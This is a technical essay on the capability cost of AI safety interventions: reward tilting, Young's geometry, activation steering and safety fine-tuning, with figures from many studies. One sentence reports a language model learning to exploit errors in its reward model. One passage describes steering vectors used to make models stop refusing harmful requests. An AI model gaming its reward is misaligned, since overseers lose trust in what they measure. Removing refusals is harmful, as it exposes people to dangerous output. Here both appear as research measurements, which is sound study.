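Now tilt q towards safety. Let s be the safety score of an answer, multiply each probability under q by e^(ws) for some small number w, and rescale. The same policy would result from adding safety to the training objective with weight tw and training again to the optimum. For small w, the KL divergence between the tilted policy and q is about ½w²Var(s), where Var(s) is the variance of the safety score among the answers that q produces. Three results follow:

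loss on the training objective: ½tw²Var(s)

gain in expected safety: w·Var(s)

change in expected score: w·Cov(r, s)

Cov(r, s), the covariance of score and safety, is positive if safer answers tend to score higher and negative if they tend to score lower. The loss on the training objective is second-order, as the hilltop argument requires, but the change in the score is first-order.

For example, suppose a model answers correctly 70% of the time and safely 50% of the time, and is correct in 60% of its safe answers and 80% of its unsafe ones. If each answer scores 1 or 0 for correctness, and likewise for safety, the variance of safety is 0.25 and its covariance with correctness is −0.05. With t = 0.1 and w = 0.1, the share of safe answers rises by about 2.5 percentage points and the share of correct answers falls by about 0.5, while the training objective falls by only 0.000125. Halving w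 halves the changes in safety and correctness but quarters the fall in the objective. Each percentage point of safety gained lowers correctness by a fifth of a point, however small w is.

The objective can fall so much less than the score because the penalty falls too. Training moved the model away from the reference until a further gain in score no longer outweighed the added penalty. A tilt towards lower-scoring answers moves the model partway back, which lowers both the score and the penalty. These two changes cancel to first order in the objective, but users notice only the lower score.

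The same formula applies to any other measure u that users care about, such as how often the model's code runs. The expected value of u changes by w·Cov(u, s), and nothing in training forces this covariance to be zero. If the penalty became so weak that the model gave only top-scoring answers, the model would be at a true optimum of the reward score, and Cov(r, s) would be zero because the score would not vary.

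The derivation assumes that training can reach any set of probabilities, which real networks can only approximate. But the result extends beyond one method of training. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) extends the tilted solution to models whose next word depends on earlier ones. It also shows that generating many answers and keeping the highest-scoring one leads to nearly the same policy for long answers, if the number of answers grows fast enough with their length.

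### Young's geometry of the tax

Young's theory of the angles between safety and capability directions applies only where capability has a slope, since a capability direction doesn't exist without one. The hilltop argument rules out such a slope. The directions lie in the n-dimensional space of activations at one layer of a model. An intervention shifts these activations by at most the budget B. Its effect on safety is the part of the shift along the safety direction, a unit vector v, and its effect on a capability is the part along that capability's direction.

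For a single capability, Young defines the tax rate as the squared cosine of the angle α between the safety and capability directions. With several capabilities, it is the squared length of the part of v that lies within the space their directions span. Rates for separate tasks add up only if the capability directions are at right angles to each other. If two capabilities overlap, the joint rate can be lower than the sum. The largest safety gain ΔS that a developer can get for a given change in capability ΔC is

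ΔS = ΔC cos α + sin α √(B² − ΔC²)

This curve is part of an ellipse. The table gives two points on it for each angle.

| Angle α | Tax rate | Safety gain with capability unchanged | Capability change at the largest safety gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 0 | +B |
| 60° | 0.25 | 0.87B | +0.5B |
| 90° | 0 | B | 0 |
| 120° | 0.25 | 0.87B | −0.5B |
| 180° | 1 | 0 | −B |

The equation implies that safety and capability rise together at an angle of zero, where ΔS equals ΔC. Young describes this angle as the hardest case, in which each gain in safety lowers capability by the same amount, but that trade-off occurs at 180 degrees. The tax rate squares the cosine, which removes its sign, so a developer who measures a rate of 0.25 still needs to find out whether safety training would harm the capability or improve it.

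Young next asks how the tax rate changes as a model's width, n, grows. A model appears to represent more features than it has dimensions, so the directions of unrelated features have to overlap slightly. If k capabilities overlap with safety only for this reason, and their directions are random, they add about k/n to the tax rate. A hundred of them in a model with 4,096 dimensions would add about 0.024. This part of the tax rate shrinks as n grows, unless k grows as fast as n.

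The other part comes from the tasks themselves and doesn't shrink. Persuasive writing and manipulative writing both require a model of the reader's beliefs, and knowledge of chemistry is useful for making dangerous compounds as well as safe ones. Young proposes telling the parts apart by measuring each task's rate across models of increasing width and checking whether it falls towards zero or levels off. So far this is a prediction. Young fits the theory to several earlier experiments, but says they don't count as evidence for it because many other theories would fit them too.

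The theory and the hilltop argument can be combined. Young divides each gradient by its length, so the tax rate doesn't depend on how steep the slope is. The first-order change in an actual benchmark score is the capability change in the table multiplied by the length of the gradient. At 120 degrees the tax rate is always 0.25, but the loss is serious if the slope is steep and negligible if training has nearly flattened it. We need both the angle and the steepness to predict the loss from a small step, and for larger steps curvature matters most. Young also notes that the analysis is local and assumes that the model represents safety and capability as straight directions.

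### Negative taxes

By the same algebra, safety work can also improve capability. A small step in the safety direction raises a capability score if that direction is less than 90 degrees from the score's gradient. In the post-training example, the score rises if safer answers tend to score higher. Both conditions require the score to have a nonzero slope, so neither can hold at an exact optimum of the score.

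*The case for a negative alignment tax*, a blog post, argues that such gains are common and that researchers should look for more of them. Its main example is training from human feedback, which makes leading models less toxic and much more useful. Companies with little interest in safety have adopted it for that reason. The post also says that rewarding each step of reasoning in OpenAI's o1 models improved both problem-solving and resistance to misuse. Its third example, building concern for others into an AI's design, is speculative.

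The size of the tax depends heavily on the baseline. The post compares GPT-4 with its base version, which had learned to continue text but had not been trained to answer requests. In the one-parameter model, suppose the base version sits at x = −0.5, with a capability of 67.5 and a safety score of 25. Post-training moves it to x = 0.1, where capability is 79.5 and safety is 43, so the tax relative to the base version is −12 points. But a developer who trained for capability alone would stop at x = 0 and score 80, and relative to that model the tax is +0.5. The first figure is a reason to do post-training, and the second is the capability a developer loses by including safety in it.

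A commenter on the post makes a similar objection, expecting that human feedback on helpfulness alone would produce a model at least as capable. Another points out that the tax is still positive if the same money would have raised capability more when spent elsewhere. In Young's geometry, at an angle of 60 degrees, the largest safety gain also raises capability by 0.5B, but moving straight along the capability gradient would have raised it by B. The post accepts that some trade-offs remain. These objections don't refute its claim that certain techniques improve the whole range of available combinations of safety and capability.

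Whether alignment training raises or lowers capability may depend on model size. A 2022 Anthropic paper quoted in the post found that it improved the capabilities of large models but reduced those of models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters. *Lying Is Just a Phase* (Amin, 2026) reports a similar reversal between scores on a test of common-sense sentence completion and a test of truthfulness. Across eight Pythia models, the two scores moved in opposite directions below roughly 3.5 billion parameters (uncertainty range 2.9 to 13.4 billion) and together above that. In model families trained on carefully selected data, the conflict did not appear at any size. This fits the idea that tasks conflict when a model has too little capacity for them. But Amin's results are weak evidence about interventions, because the correlations compare separate models of different sizes and do not follow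 one model through safety training.

It may be more realistic to aim for safety interventions that leave capability almost unchanged than for ones that improve it. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes adding synthetic text to a model's training data to make it better aligned, and reports only a marginal effect on general capabilities. Even where a safety intervention would improve capability, ordinary capability training can produce the same gain first. The model is then closer to the optimum, and the safety intervention no longer improves its capability.

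## How does capability change as steering gets stronger?

When steering is very weak, a language model loses little capability, and its next-word prediction worsens in proportion to the square of the steering strength. Two explanations account for this relationship, and only one requires the model to be at an optimum. Noticeably changing the model's behaviour often takes stronger steering, at which average scores on a general knowledge test fall by anywhere from a couple of percentage points to about 18.

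### Making a steering vector

Suppose a researcher wants a model to flatter users less. The researcher collects several hundred questions, each with a frank answer and a flattering one, and runs the model on both versions. At any given layer, the frank version produces a list of activations h⁺ and the flattering version a list h⁻. The steering vector is the average difference:

v = average of (h⁺ − h⁻)

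Averaging cancels most of what is specific to each question and leaves what the frank answers share. Steering replaces the activations x at the chosen layer with x + αv, where v is the steering vector and the coefficient α is the strength.

Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, applied this method, known as contrastive activation addition, at every layer of four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The vectors worked best between a third and a half of the way through three of the models, and about two-thirds of the way through the fourth. Vectors and the activations they are added to vary in length, so a coefficient of 2 may be a much larger step in one study than in another. Raj therefore also reports the length of the added vector as a fraction of the typical length of the activations at that layer.

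Persona vectors, introduced in 2025, automate the first stage. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that a developer supplies only a written description of a character trait. The vector is again the difference between two group averages, and the developer uses the one from the layer where it has the strongest effect. A negative coefficient suppresses the trait, which could help when fine-tuning has introduced it by accident.

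### The theorems of Wolf and colleagues

Wolf and colleagues were the first to argue directly that, as steering gets stronger, its benefit grows linearly and the capability loss grows quadratically. They built each steering vector from 128 pairs of statements, using the direction along which the pairs differed most instead of the average difference. They added the vectors at nine layers at once for harmfulness and twenty for racial bias.

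Their alignment score B is the probability of an aligned answer minus the probability of a misaligned one, so it runs from −1 to +1. If B₀ is the score without steering and r is the coefficient, their first theorem is

B ≥ tanh(mr + arctanh B₀)

where m is a constant and tanh is an S-shaped function, nearly straight in the middle and flat at both ends. The theorem assumes that steering shifts the activations in the last layer by a distance proportional to r. It also assumes that this shift separates aligned from misaligned answers by at least some fixed margin.

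At r = 0, this lower limit rises at a rate of m(1 − B₀²). The rate is 0.75m for a model that starts at B₀ = −0.5, but only about 0.1m at B₀ = −0.95. A model that almost always misbehaves may therefore respond very little to a small amount of steering.

Their second theorem concerns the probability P of a correct answer to a question unrelated to the steered behaviour. Slightly simplified, it is

P ≤ P₀ / (P₀ + (1 − P₀)·a·(1 + ½k²r²))

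where P₀ is the probability without steering, k sets how fast the limit falls and a, at most 1, allows for slack. The theorem assumes that steering pushes the T most likely answers up or down at random, with no preference for the correct one. It holds with probability 1 − 2/T.

This is an upper limit on capability, so it shows that strong steering must eventually do harm, but not that weak steering does little harm. The limit is also loose at a coefficient of zero, because a was at most 0.5 in their results. With P₀ = 0.7, a = 0.45 and k = 0.5, the limit starts at 84% and doesn't fall below the original 70% until the coefficient passes 3. The evidence that weak steering does little harm comes from their experiments.

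In those experiments, Wolf and colleagues steered Llama 2 13B, which had no safety training, towards harmless and non-racist answers. They steered the safety-trained chat version towards harmful and racist ones. They repeated the work on Llama 3.1 8B. They measured behaviour on 100 harmful requests and 100 racist statements. In the Llama 2 models, the behaviour scores followed the predicted S-shape, and a steering coefficient of 2.5 was enough to flip the sign of the score for every behaviour.

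To measure capability, they used 100 questions from each of several MMLU subjects, including international law and medical genetics, and recorded the probability the model assigned to the correct letter. This probability was highest near zero steering and fell roughly as a parabola on both sides. At a steering strength of 2.5, they judged the loss to be "still not too great". The chat version's score on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, followed a similar curve but fell faster on one side than the other.

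Fitting the formula to the MMLU curves gave values of k between 0.33 and 0.66. Wolf and colleagues also estimated k directly, by recording how far steering moved the scores of the ten most likely answers relative to the correct one. These movements formed a bell curve whose width grew in proportion to the coefficient, implying a k between 0.1 and 0.4. The two ranges barely overlap, though Wolf and colleagues treat them as consistent. The difference matters because k is squared in the formula, so a k of 0.66 implies four times the loss of 0.33. We would expect the fitted values to be higher than the measured ones if steering did some systematic harm on top of the random noise.

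### How random noise produces a square

Suppose that on each of many questions, a model has a 70% chance of giving the right answer and a 30% chance of giving one particular wrong answer. Each unit of steering strength shifts the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between those two probabilities, by half a unit. The shift is toward the right answer on half of the questions and toward the wrong answer on the other half.

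| Strength | Questions pushed towards the right answer | Questions pushed away from it | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.0% | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 0.5 | 75.0% | 64.5% | 69.7% |
| 1 | 79.4% | 58.6% | 69.0% |

The model's accuracy on each question changes roughly in proportion to the steering strength. Average accuracy falls by about 0.26 points at a strength of 0.5 and by 1.02 points at a strength of 1, about four times as much. The first-order changes cancel in the average, leaving a second-order loss because a push upwards from 70% raises accuracy slightly less than an equal push downwards lowers it.

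This calculation doesn't use the zero gradient behind the hilltop argument, so even a half-trained model would show the same curve.

The noise can also raise the average. If the model starts at 30% on every question, a steering strength of 1 raises the average to about 31%. Random noise pulls answers towards guessing, and Wolf and colleagues show that with four choices the average can't stay above 25% as the strength grows without limit. A capable model's average falls because it starts well above 25% on most questions.

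### How perfect training produces the same curve

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) later gave the hilltop version of the result. It analysed a simplified language model that has learned its training text perfectly, so that its probability for every next word matches the frequency in the text. In this model, steering multiplies the probability of each word z by e^(αM(z)) and then rescales. M(z) is large for words that are much more likely after the positive examples than after the negative ones. This is the same tilt as in the earlier discussion of post-training, with M in place of the safety score.

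For small α, they prove that the next-word loss rises by ½α²Var(M), where Var(M) is the variance of M among the model's predictions, averaged over contexts. There is no first-order term. We can see why by working out what that term would be in an imperfect model:

first-order change in loss = α × (average M in the model's predictions − average M in the real text)

If the model predicts cheerful words exactly as often as they occur, steering towards cheerfulness has no first-order effect on the loss. If it predicts them too often, a little steering towards gloom lowers the loss. For the first-order effect to be zero, the model only has to be correct on average about the words that the steering vector promotes.

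Taimeskhanov and colleagues then measured next-word loss on a million tokens of web text in eleven real models, from a one-layer network with 9 million parameters to Qwen 3 with 8 billion. They steered towards twelve concepts, such as joy, lying and sycophancy, using vectors built much like persona vectors. In every model, loss plotted against steering strength formed a U around zero. They credit an earlier group with observing the quadratic trend in 2024, and add that it holds only near zero. MMLU scores also fell as they steered harder towards "evil".

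### Telling the two explanations apart

Both explanations can be right because they concern different scores. Perfect training makes the average next-word loss flat around the trained model, while the noise argument applies to the probability of the right answer on unrelated questions. Even a perfect text predictor may give the correct answer only 70% of the time, because people write it only that often, and steering could raise that figure in proportion to its strength.

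The simplest test is to steer by equal amounts in both directions. If C(α) is the capability score at strength α, the first-order change is half the difference C(α) − C(−α). The second-order change is the average of C(α) and C(−α), minus C(0). In the earlier one-parameter model, capability is 80 − 50x², so if training stops at x = 0.02, capability is 79.98. Raising x by 0.1 from there gives 79.28, and lowering it by 0.1 gives 79.68. The test correctly gives a first-order change of −0.2 and a second-order change of −0.5.

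Researchers could run this test on each task separately. If the noise argument is right, individual questions will have slopes of both signs, and the average slope for a task will shrink towards zero as they add more questions. A slope that remains after thousands of questions would mean that the vector systematically helps or harms that skill. This would be inconsistent with both explanations, but we would expect it where training has left a nonzero gradient.

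A leftover slope also moves the peak away from zero, to −0.02 in the example. *Angular Steering* (2025) reports results that might reflect such a shift. It rotates activations within a plane instead of adding a vector, and it tests every 10 degrees of the full circle. Benchmark scores mostly held steady, except for a drop in one 3-billion-parameter model, and in many cases they exceeded the unsteered score. But these were short versions of standard benchmarks, and with 36 angles to compare, some would probably beat the baseline by luck. A U-shaped curve over a wide range of strengths can't show whether the peak moved either, because a small shift in its lowest point would be invisible.

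Steering the same model at several stages of its training would test the hilltop explanation. If that explanation is right, the slope should shrink as training proceeds, whereas random noise would produce no average slope at any stage. Steering with random vectors would test the noise explanation, which implies that a safety vector harms unrelated skills no more than a random vector that disturbs the answers equally. Raj tested random vectors matched in this way and found that they had almost no effect on the targeted behaviour, but does not report their effect on capability.

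### What useful strengths cost

The researchers who introduced contrastive activation addition in 2024 found that steering at strengths of +1 and −1 lowered MMLU scores by only a couple of percentage points, according to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026). But large strengths made the model's writing worse.

In the same year, Anthropic evaluated a related technique, feature steering, using it to reduce social bias in Claude 3 Sonnet. A second network, a sparse autoencoder, learns to split activations into many components, called features, many of which correspond to recognisable ideas. An operator then turns chosen features up or down. Wolf and colleagues cite the results as showing trends similar to their own. In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) emphasise the limitations of feature steering, including unpredictable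 effects on other behaviours and less coherent writing at extreme settings.

Sprejer and colleagues then measured the capability loss from Auto Steer, a tool from the company Goodfire that chooses which features to steer, and how strongly, based on a written request. They used it to steer two Llama models toward 14 styles, such as "humorous" and "concise", as the models reasoned through 171 MMLU questions. Another language model scored how well each response matched the requested style.

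| Method | Style score, 8B model | Accuracy, 8B model | Style score, 70B model | Accuracy, 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No request | 2.78 | 64.1% | 3.09 | 85.5% |
| Request in the prompt | 2.98 | 66.2% | 3.11 | 86.9% |
| Auto Steer | 3.34 | 46.3% | 3.57 | 73.4% |

Auto Steer changed the style more than a written request did, but accuracy fell by 18 points in the smaller model and 12 in the larger one. The loss depended heavily on the style: the smaller model's accuracy was 60.8% when it was steered to be concise and 24.7% when it was steered to be educational. Some of this loss is incoherence rather than lost knowledge, because Sprejer and colleagues counted a response as wrong if it lacked a properly marked answer. Auto Steer also sets the steering strength automatically, so there is only one point on the curve for each style. The results are equally compatible with a steep first-order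 loss and with a quadratic loss where the steering was pushed too far.

Other comparisons also favour prompting. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports an average coherence score of 49.3 under steering and about 88 under prompting. The broadest comparison, *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), tested 23 methods on two Gemma 2 models with up to 500 target concepts. Raising the strength generally increased both the intended effect and the side effects. No activation steering method had a stronger effect than prompting without worse side effects. Methods that trained their vectors tended to do better than those that only computed them from examples.

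How much capability a model loses depends on both the steering method and the model. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compares three ways of steering towards honesty and compassion. One lowered scores on all three capability tests even at its recommended strengths, and another largely preserved them. The third preserved capability on a Qwen model but not on a Llama model when the target was honesty. The Llama model lost capability because its activations on ordinary prompts fell near or below the boundary the method uses to detect honesty.

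### Steering within a fixed budget

If steering at strength α produces a gain of gα and a capability loss of cα², a developer who will accept a loss of b points can steer at a strength of up to √(b/c). Any accepted loss above zero therefore allows some steering, and tripling the accepted loss raises the gain by a factor of about 1.7.

Raj tested steering with capability loss limited to 1, 3 or 5 percentage points on MMLU and two other tests. The experiment covered seven behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal and hallucination, in four models and both directions, for a total of 56 cases. For each case, Raj tried four steering strengths and chose the most effective one that stayed within the limit. With a 1-point limit, the best choice in 32 cases was not to steer at all. Of the other 24 settings, only 9 stayed within the limit on new questions. With a 3-point limit, 55 cases allowed some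 steering, and 40 of those settings both changed the behaviour and stayed within the limit on new data.

The 1-point result is weaker evidence against the hilltop argument than it seems. The lowest strength Raj tried was 0.5, so a smaller one might have kept the loss within the limit. Raj also required 95% confidence that the loss was within the limit. If steering had no average effect but changed one answer in twenty from right to wrong or the reverse, sampling error alone on 1,500 questions would put the lower confidence bound about a point below zero. Raj acknowledges this problem.

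The losses were more serious in skills outside the budget. At the 3-point settings, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell by 10.24 points on average. Perplexity, a measure of next-word error, rose by 6.63% on Wikipedia text. The mathematics test had only 64 questions, and the drop was statistically clear in just 14 of the 56 cases, but the average drop is large. A mathematical solution needs many consecutive correct steps, so small errors may accumulate in a way that multiple-choice tests don't reveal.

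Raj also found that the gain can disappear when models write freely instead of choosing between two answers. Another language model rated the responses from 0 to 4 for each behaviour. As expected, the sycophancy rating fell from 2.29 without steering to 1.35 after steering against it, and rose to 2.77 after steering towards it. The hallucination rating rose from 1.86 to about 2.08 whichever way Raj steered. If that result holds up, the unsteered models were already close to their minimum for hallucination along that vector, so safety had no slope there and a small step could not produce the first-order improvement expected from the argument.

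### Reducing the damage

A developer can also look for a less harmful step that achieves the same change in behaviour. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, define the damage from moving the activations from h to x as

(x − h)'Σ(x − h)

where Σ is a table of numbers computed from the model's activations on ordinary text. It makes a step more costly in directions that ordinary text uses heavily. The expression has the same form as the capability cost ½d'Ad in the earlier formula for the price of safety. But A measures how capability actually curves, while Σ only describes which activations are common.

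In a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, Nguyen and colleagues found a correlation stronger than −0.9 between this damage and accuracy on each of six benchmarks. Damage grows with the square of the step, so if accuracy also falls with the square of the step, the relation between them should be nearly linear. But the correlation is weak evidence that the loss is quadratic, because any two quantities that both worsen as steering gets stronger will be highly correlated.

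The COAST method keeps the length of the activations fixed and searches for the least damaging way to turn them towards the target by a given amount. The tests steered models to stop refusing harmful requests, the reverse of a safety intervention. In Gemma 2 9B, ordinary vector addition lowered benchmark performance by 10–20% at strengths that succeeded 30–40% of the time. COAST reached similar success rates with up to 20% better accuracy.

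Most of that improvement seems to come from preserving the length. A simple rotation towards the target did almost as well as COAST, even though it ignores Σ. In Llama 3.1 8B, the rotation succeeded 51.67% of the time with an average accuracy of 65.95%, compared with 52.13% and 65.70% for COAST. This fits a third explanation of the loss, from *Why Steering Works* (2026). During training, a model's activations settle into a limited region, and later layers learn to process only activations in or near it. Adding a long vector can push activations outside that region, where later layers process them less reliably.

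Wolf and colleagues show that one step of preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, is equivalent to steering with the learning rate as the coefficient. Fine-tuning takes many such steps and can change direction between them, so its effects on unrelated skills may not resemble random noise. For this reason, they expect fine-tuning to preserve helpfulness better than steering does.

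## What does safety fine-tuning cost?

Safety fine-tuning has lowered some models' capability scores by less than a percentage point and cut others' reasoning scores in half. The loss depends mainly on how far the training moves the model and in which directions. In one set of experiments, taking half the step gave half the safety gain but, on most capability tests, only about a quarter to a third of the loss, which is close to what the hilltop argument predicts.

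### Two kinds of safety training

Supervised safety training uses examples that pair a harmful request with a refusal. Training raises the probability of each word of the refusal, as pre-training does for ordinary text. The loss does not measure the model's other abilities. How much the model's weights change depends on the learning rate, the number of examples and the number of passes through them (epochs).

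In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and a scoring program rates them. *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (Niu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) starts from GRPO, a common version of this method. The model writes several answers to each request, a safety classifier scores them, and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely. The objective also subtracts the KL penalty for moving away from the reference model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) learns from pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model, and its formula includes a similar penalty.

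The penalty limits how much the model's answers change, however far its parameters move. If each answer gets a score between 0 and 1, such as 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect, a KL divergence of D can change the average score by at most √(D/2). A divergence of 0.02 can change accuracy by at most 10 percentage points, and a divergence of 0.0002 by at most 1 point.

This guarantee covers only the kind of request on which training measures the divergence, so a penalty measured on harmful requests gives no guarantee about accuracy on mathematics problems. The guarantee also weakens as answers get longer, because divergence adds up with each word. If a model diverges by 0.0001 per word, the total reaches 1 over 10,000 words of reasoning. The limit on the change in accuracy is then 71 points, which is too loose to be useful.

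### Reward and the square root of KL divergence

In the earlier discussion of post-training, the best policy multiplied the reference probability of each answer by e^(r/t), where r was the reward and t the strength of the penalty. Write w for 1/t. When w is small, the policy's divergence from the reference is about ½w²Var(r), and its expected reward rises by about w·Var(r). Eliminating w gives

gain in reward = √(2 · Var(r) · KL)

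The optimal policy gains at least as much reward as any other policy with the same KL divergence. The gain should therefore grow with the square root of the divergence, so a quarter of the divergence is enough for half the gain.

Suppose a model answers safely half the time, and the reward is 1 for a safe answer and 0 for an unsafe one. The table compares the formula with the exact calculation.

| Share of safe answers | KL divergence needed | Share the formula predicts at that divergence |
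|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.005 | 55.0% |
| 60% | 0.020 | 60.0% |
| 70% | 0.082 | 70.3% |
| 90% | 0.368 | 92.9% |
| 100% | 0.693 | 108.9% |

Gaining the first five points of safety takes a divergence of 0.005, and gaining the last ten takes a further 0.325. The formula fails near the top of the safety scale because the model runs out of unsafe answers to replace. If rewards followed a bell curve instead, the formula would be exact for steps of any size.

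Experiments in 2022 found roughly this pattern. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic reported that reward rose roughly linearly with the square root of KL divergence. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton at OpenAI trained language models against one reward model and scored the results with a second, which stood in for human opinion. For reinforcement learning, they fitted the second model's score with d(α − β log d), where d is the square root of the divergence and α and β are constants. This score first rises with d, then flattens and eventually falls as the language model learns to exploit errors in the reward model it is trained against.

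These curves support the fourth step of the hilltop argument, that the quantity being added still has a slope at the start. They don't support the third step, because they don't measure capability. Changes in accuracy are limited to √(D/2), which also grows with the square root of the divergence. A KL penalty alone therefore allows capability to fall as fast as reward rises. If the loss is only second-order, that must be because capability itself is flat at the start.

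### From InstructGPT to reasoning models

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that made this kind of training standard. The training made the model worse at reading comprehension and French-to-English translation, among other tasks. Mixing ordinary pre-training text into the reinforcement learning reversed much of the damage. Strengthening the KL penalty substantially reduced the reward and never fully restored reading comprehension, which makes sense if the penalty mainly preserves behaviour on the training requests.

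The largest measured losses are in reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) gave s1.1-32B, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, supervised safety training on 1,000 examples for five epochs. They tried two sets of examples. DirectRefusal pairs each harmful question with a short, fixed piece of reasoning and a refusal, while SafeChain contains long chains of thought.

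| Version of the model | Average accuracy on three reasoning tests | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Then trained on DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| Then trained on SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |

DirectRefusal nearly eliminated harmful answers but left the model reasoning worse than it had before its reasoning training. The safety training took only about ten minutes on eight processors, but it changed the model's answers substantially. Raising the share of harmless answers from 39.6% to 99.2% requires a KL divergence of at least 0.88 on the questions tested, more than 40 times what the model in the previous table needed to go from 50% to 60%.

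DirectRefusal reduced harmful answers twice as much as SafeChain and lowered accuracy 4.4 times as much, close to the fourfold loss a second-order effect would produce. But the two sets of examples change the model in different directions, so this could be a coincidence. Results for another model, LIMO-32B, don't fit the pattern. SafeChain lowered its accuracy on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, by 8 points and left it slightly more harmful than before.

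Huang and colleagues suggest that safety examples do less damage when they resemble the model's own writing. SafeChain's examples came from a DeepSeek model, and training on them lowered the GPQA score of a related 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model by only 1 point. The safety gain was also small, with harmful answers falling from 50.7% to 42.1%. Short reasoning in the examples may also reduce capability, since a model that learns to think briefly about harmful questions may do the same with mathematics. The evidence for this is mixed, and *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites work in which shorter reasoning gave a better trade-off between safety and reasoning.

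### Changing fewer directions

In *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025) repeated the DirectRefusal training using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which restricts how the weights can change. LoRA freezes each table of weights W and trains two thin tables, B and A, whose product BA is added to W. The number of columns in B, called the rank, limits how many independent directions the change can have. For a table of 5,000 by 5,000 weights, ordinary training adjusts 25 million numbers, while LoRA with a rank of 1 adjusts 10,000.

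LoRA made three reasoning models, with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters, about as safe as full training did, while their accuracy on mathematics, science and programming tests stayed close to its original level. The 14-billion-parameter model became slightly worse at programming and the 8-billion-parameter model slightly worse at competition mathematics, while the 7-billion-parameter model improved on several tests. A rank of 1 was enough for the best or nearly the best trade-off between safety and accuracy, whereas full training changed most layers of the largest model in the equivalent of 40 to 100 directions.

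This apparent conflict with the Le Chatelier principle arises because supervised training on refusals contains no capability term. The principle assumes that the developer optimizes capability and safety together, in which case freeing more parameters can only reduce the capability lost for a given safety gain. When the training targets only refusals, the extra freedom, most of which LoRA removes, lets the model drift in directions that harm reasoning and add no safety.

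Xue and Mirzasoleiman explain this similarly, using a simplified linear model. If LoRA's rank is higher than the safety task needs, the harm to the original skill is roughly proportional to the excess rank divided by the number of dimensions the skill occupies. They infer that LoRA works best when safety is a simple change and the skill to preserve is complex. As the theory predicts, LoRA stopped helping when they tried to preserve instruction following instead of reasoning.

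*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* provides more evidence of this weakness. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, Llama 3.1 8B scored 67.3% before safety training, 57.1% after full supervised training and 51.2% after the same training with LoRA. When DPO followed, the scores fell to 43.3% with full training and 16.8% with LoRA. A low rank limits how many directions the model can move in, but not how far it moves. The LoRA runs used a learning rate of 0.0001, 100 times the 0.000001 given for ordinary training, so they may have moved the model a long way in a few directions.

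### Steering around capability

Developers can also choose weight changes that have little effect on capability. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* describes a method that freezes the parameters most important for reasoning. Niu and colleagues restrict the changes more precisely. They run 1,000 examples of common sense, mathematics and programming through the model, record the inputs K that reach each weight matrix W, and allow only changes Δ for which ΔK is almost zero. Since (W + Δ)K = WK + ΔK, each layer's output on those examples stays nearly the same even if Δ is large.

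On Qwen 2.5 7B, this method reduced the success rate of attacks in one safety test from 41.9% to 19.5%. The model's score on GSM8K, the school mathematics test, went from 81.7% to 82.0%. On Llama 3 8B, the method raised the GSM8K score from 75.4% to 76.4%, while DPO on safety labels lowered it to 62.6%. Niu and colleagues report that most capability losses were within 1%. The largest, on an instruction-following test, was about 3 points.

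The method restricts the direction of the parameter change and uses no KL penalty. When Niu and colleagues ran GRPO without the penalty, the model became safe but lost much of its general capability. With the penalty, it kept its capability but gained far less safety. Restricting the direction preserved both capability and the safety gain, although the parameters appeared to move further than in either GRPO run. Recording a larger number of general examples leaves fewer directions free. When Niu and colleagues increased the number from 500 to 2,000, capability improved and safety declined.

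*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* subtracts capability gradients, computed from 200 examples of helpfulness and 200 of truthfulness, from each safety update. This protects only against first-order losses of capability. The method does preserve capability, which suggests that ordinary safety training causes a first-order loss.

That inference is hasty. The subtraction can help even when the first-order capability loss is zero at the start, because the method recomputes the gradients during training. Once the model leaves an optimum, capability has a slope, and the curvature determines how steep it becomes. In the earlier two-parameter model, capability was 80 − 50x² − ½y² and safety was 40 + 30x + 3y. Capability has no slope at x = y = 0, so the method does not restrict a first step along the safety gradient, to x = 0.1 and y = 0.01. This step raises safety by 3.03 points and lowers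 capability by 0.5. Capability now slopes steeply in x, so the method steers later updates towards y. By moving along a path of equal capability, the model can raise the total safety gain to 4.24 points with no further capability loss.

### Was the slope there at the start?

The supervised runs on Qwen 2.5 7B also include the version, already described for preference training, that computes the gradients only once. This is a better test because it removes only the slope that existed at the start.

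| Test | Points lost in ordinary safety training | Share of loss avoided, gradients computed once | Share avoided, gradients updated every 30 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (broad knowledge) | 1.5 | 86% | 81% |
| IFEval (instructions) | 7.0 | 11% | 82% |
| SimpleQA (short facts) | 2.5 | 9% | 111% |

For IFEval and SimpleQA, the initial slope explains only about a tenth of the drop in score, and the rest arose during training. MMLU shows signs of an initial slope, but its score fell by only 1.5 points, so a little noise could change the result. The gradients also come from substitute examples rather than the tests, so they may miss part of the slope on the tests.

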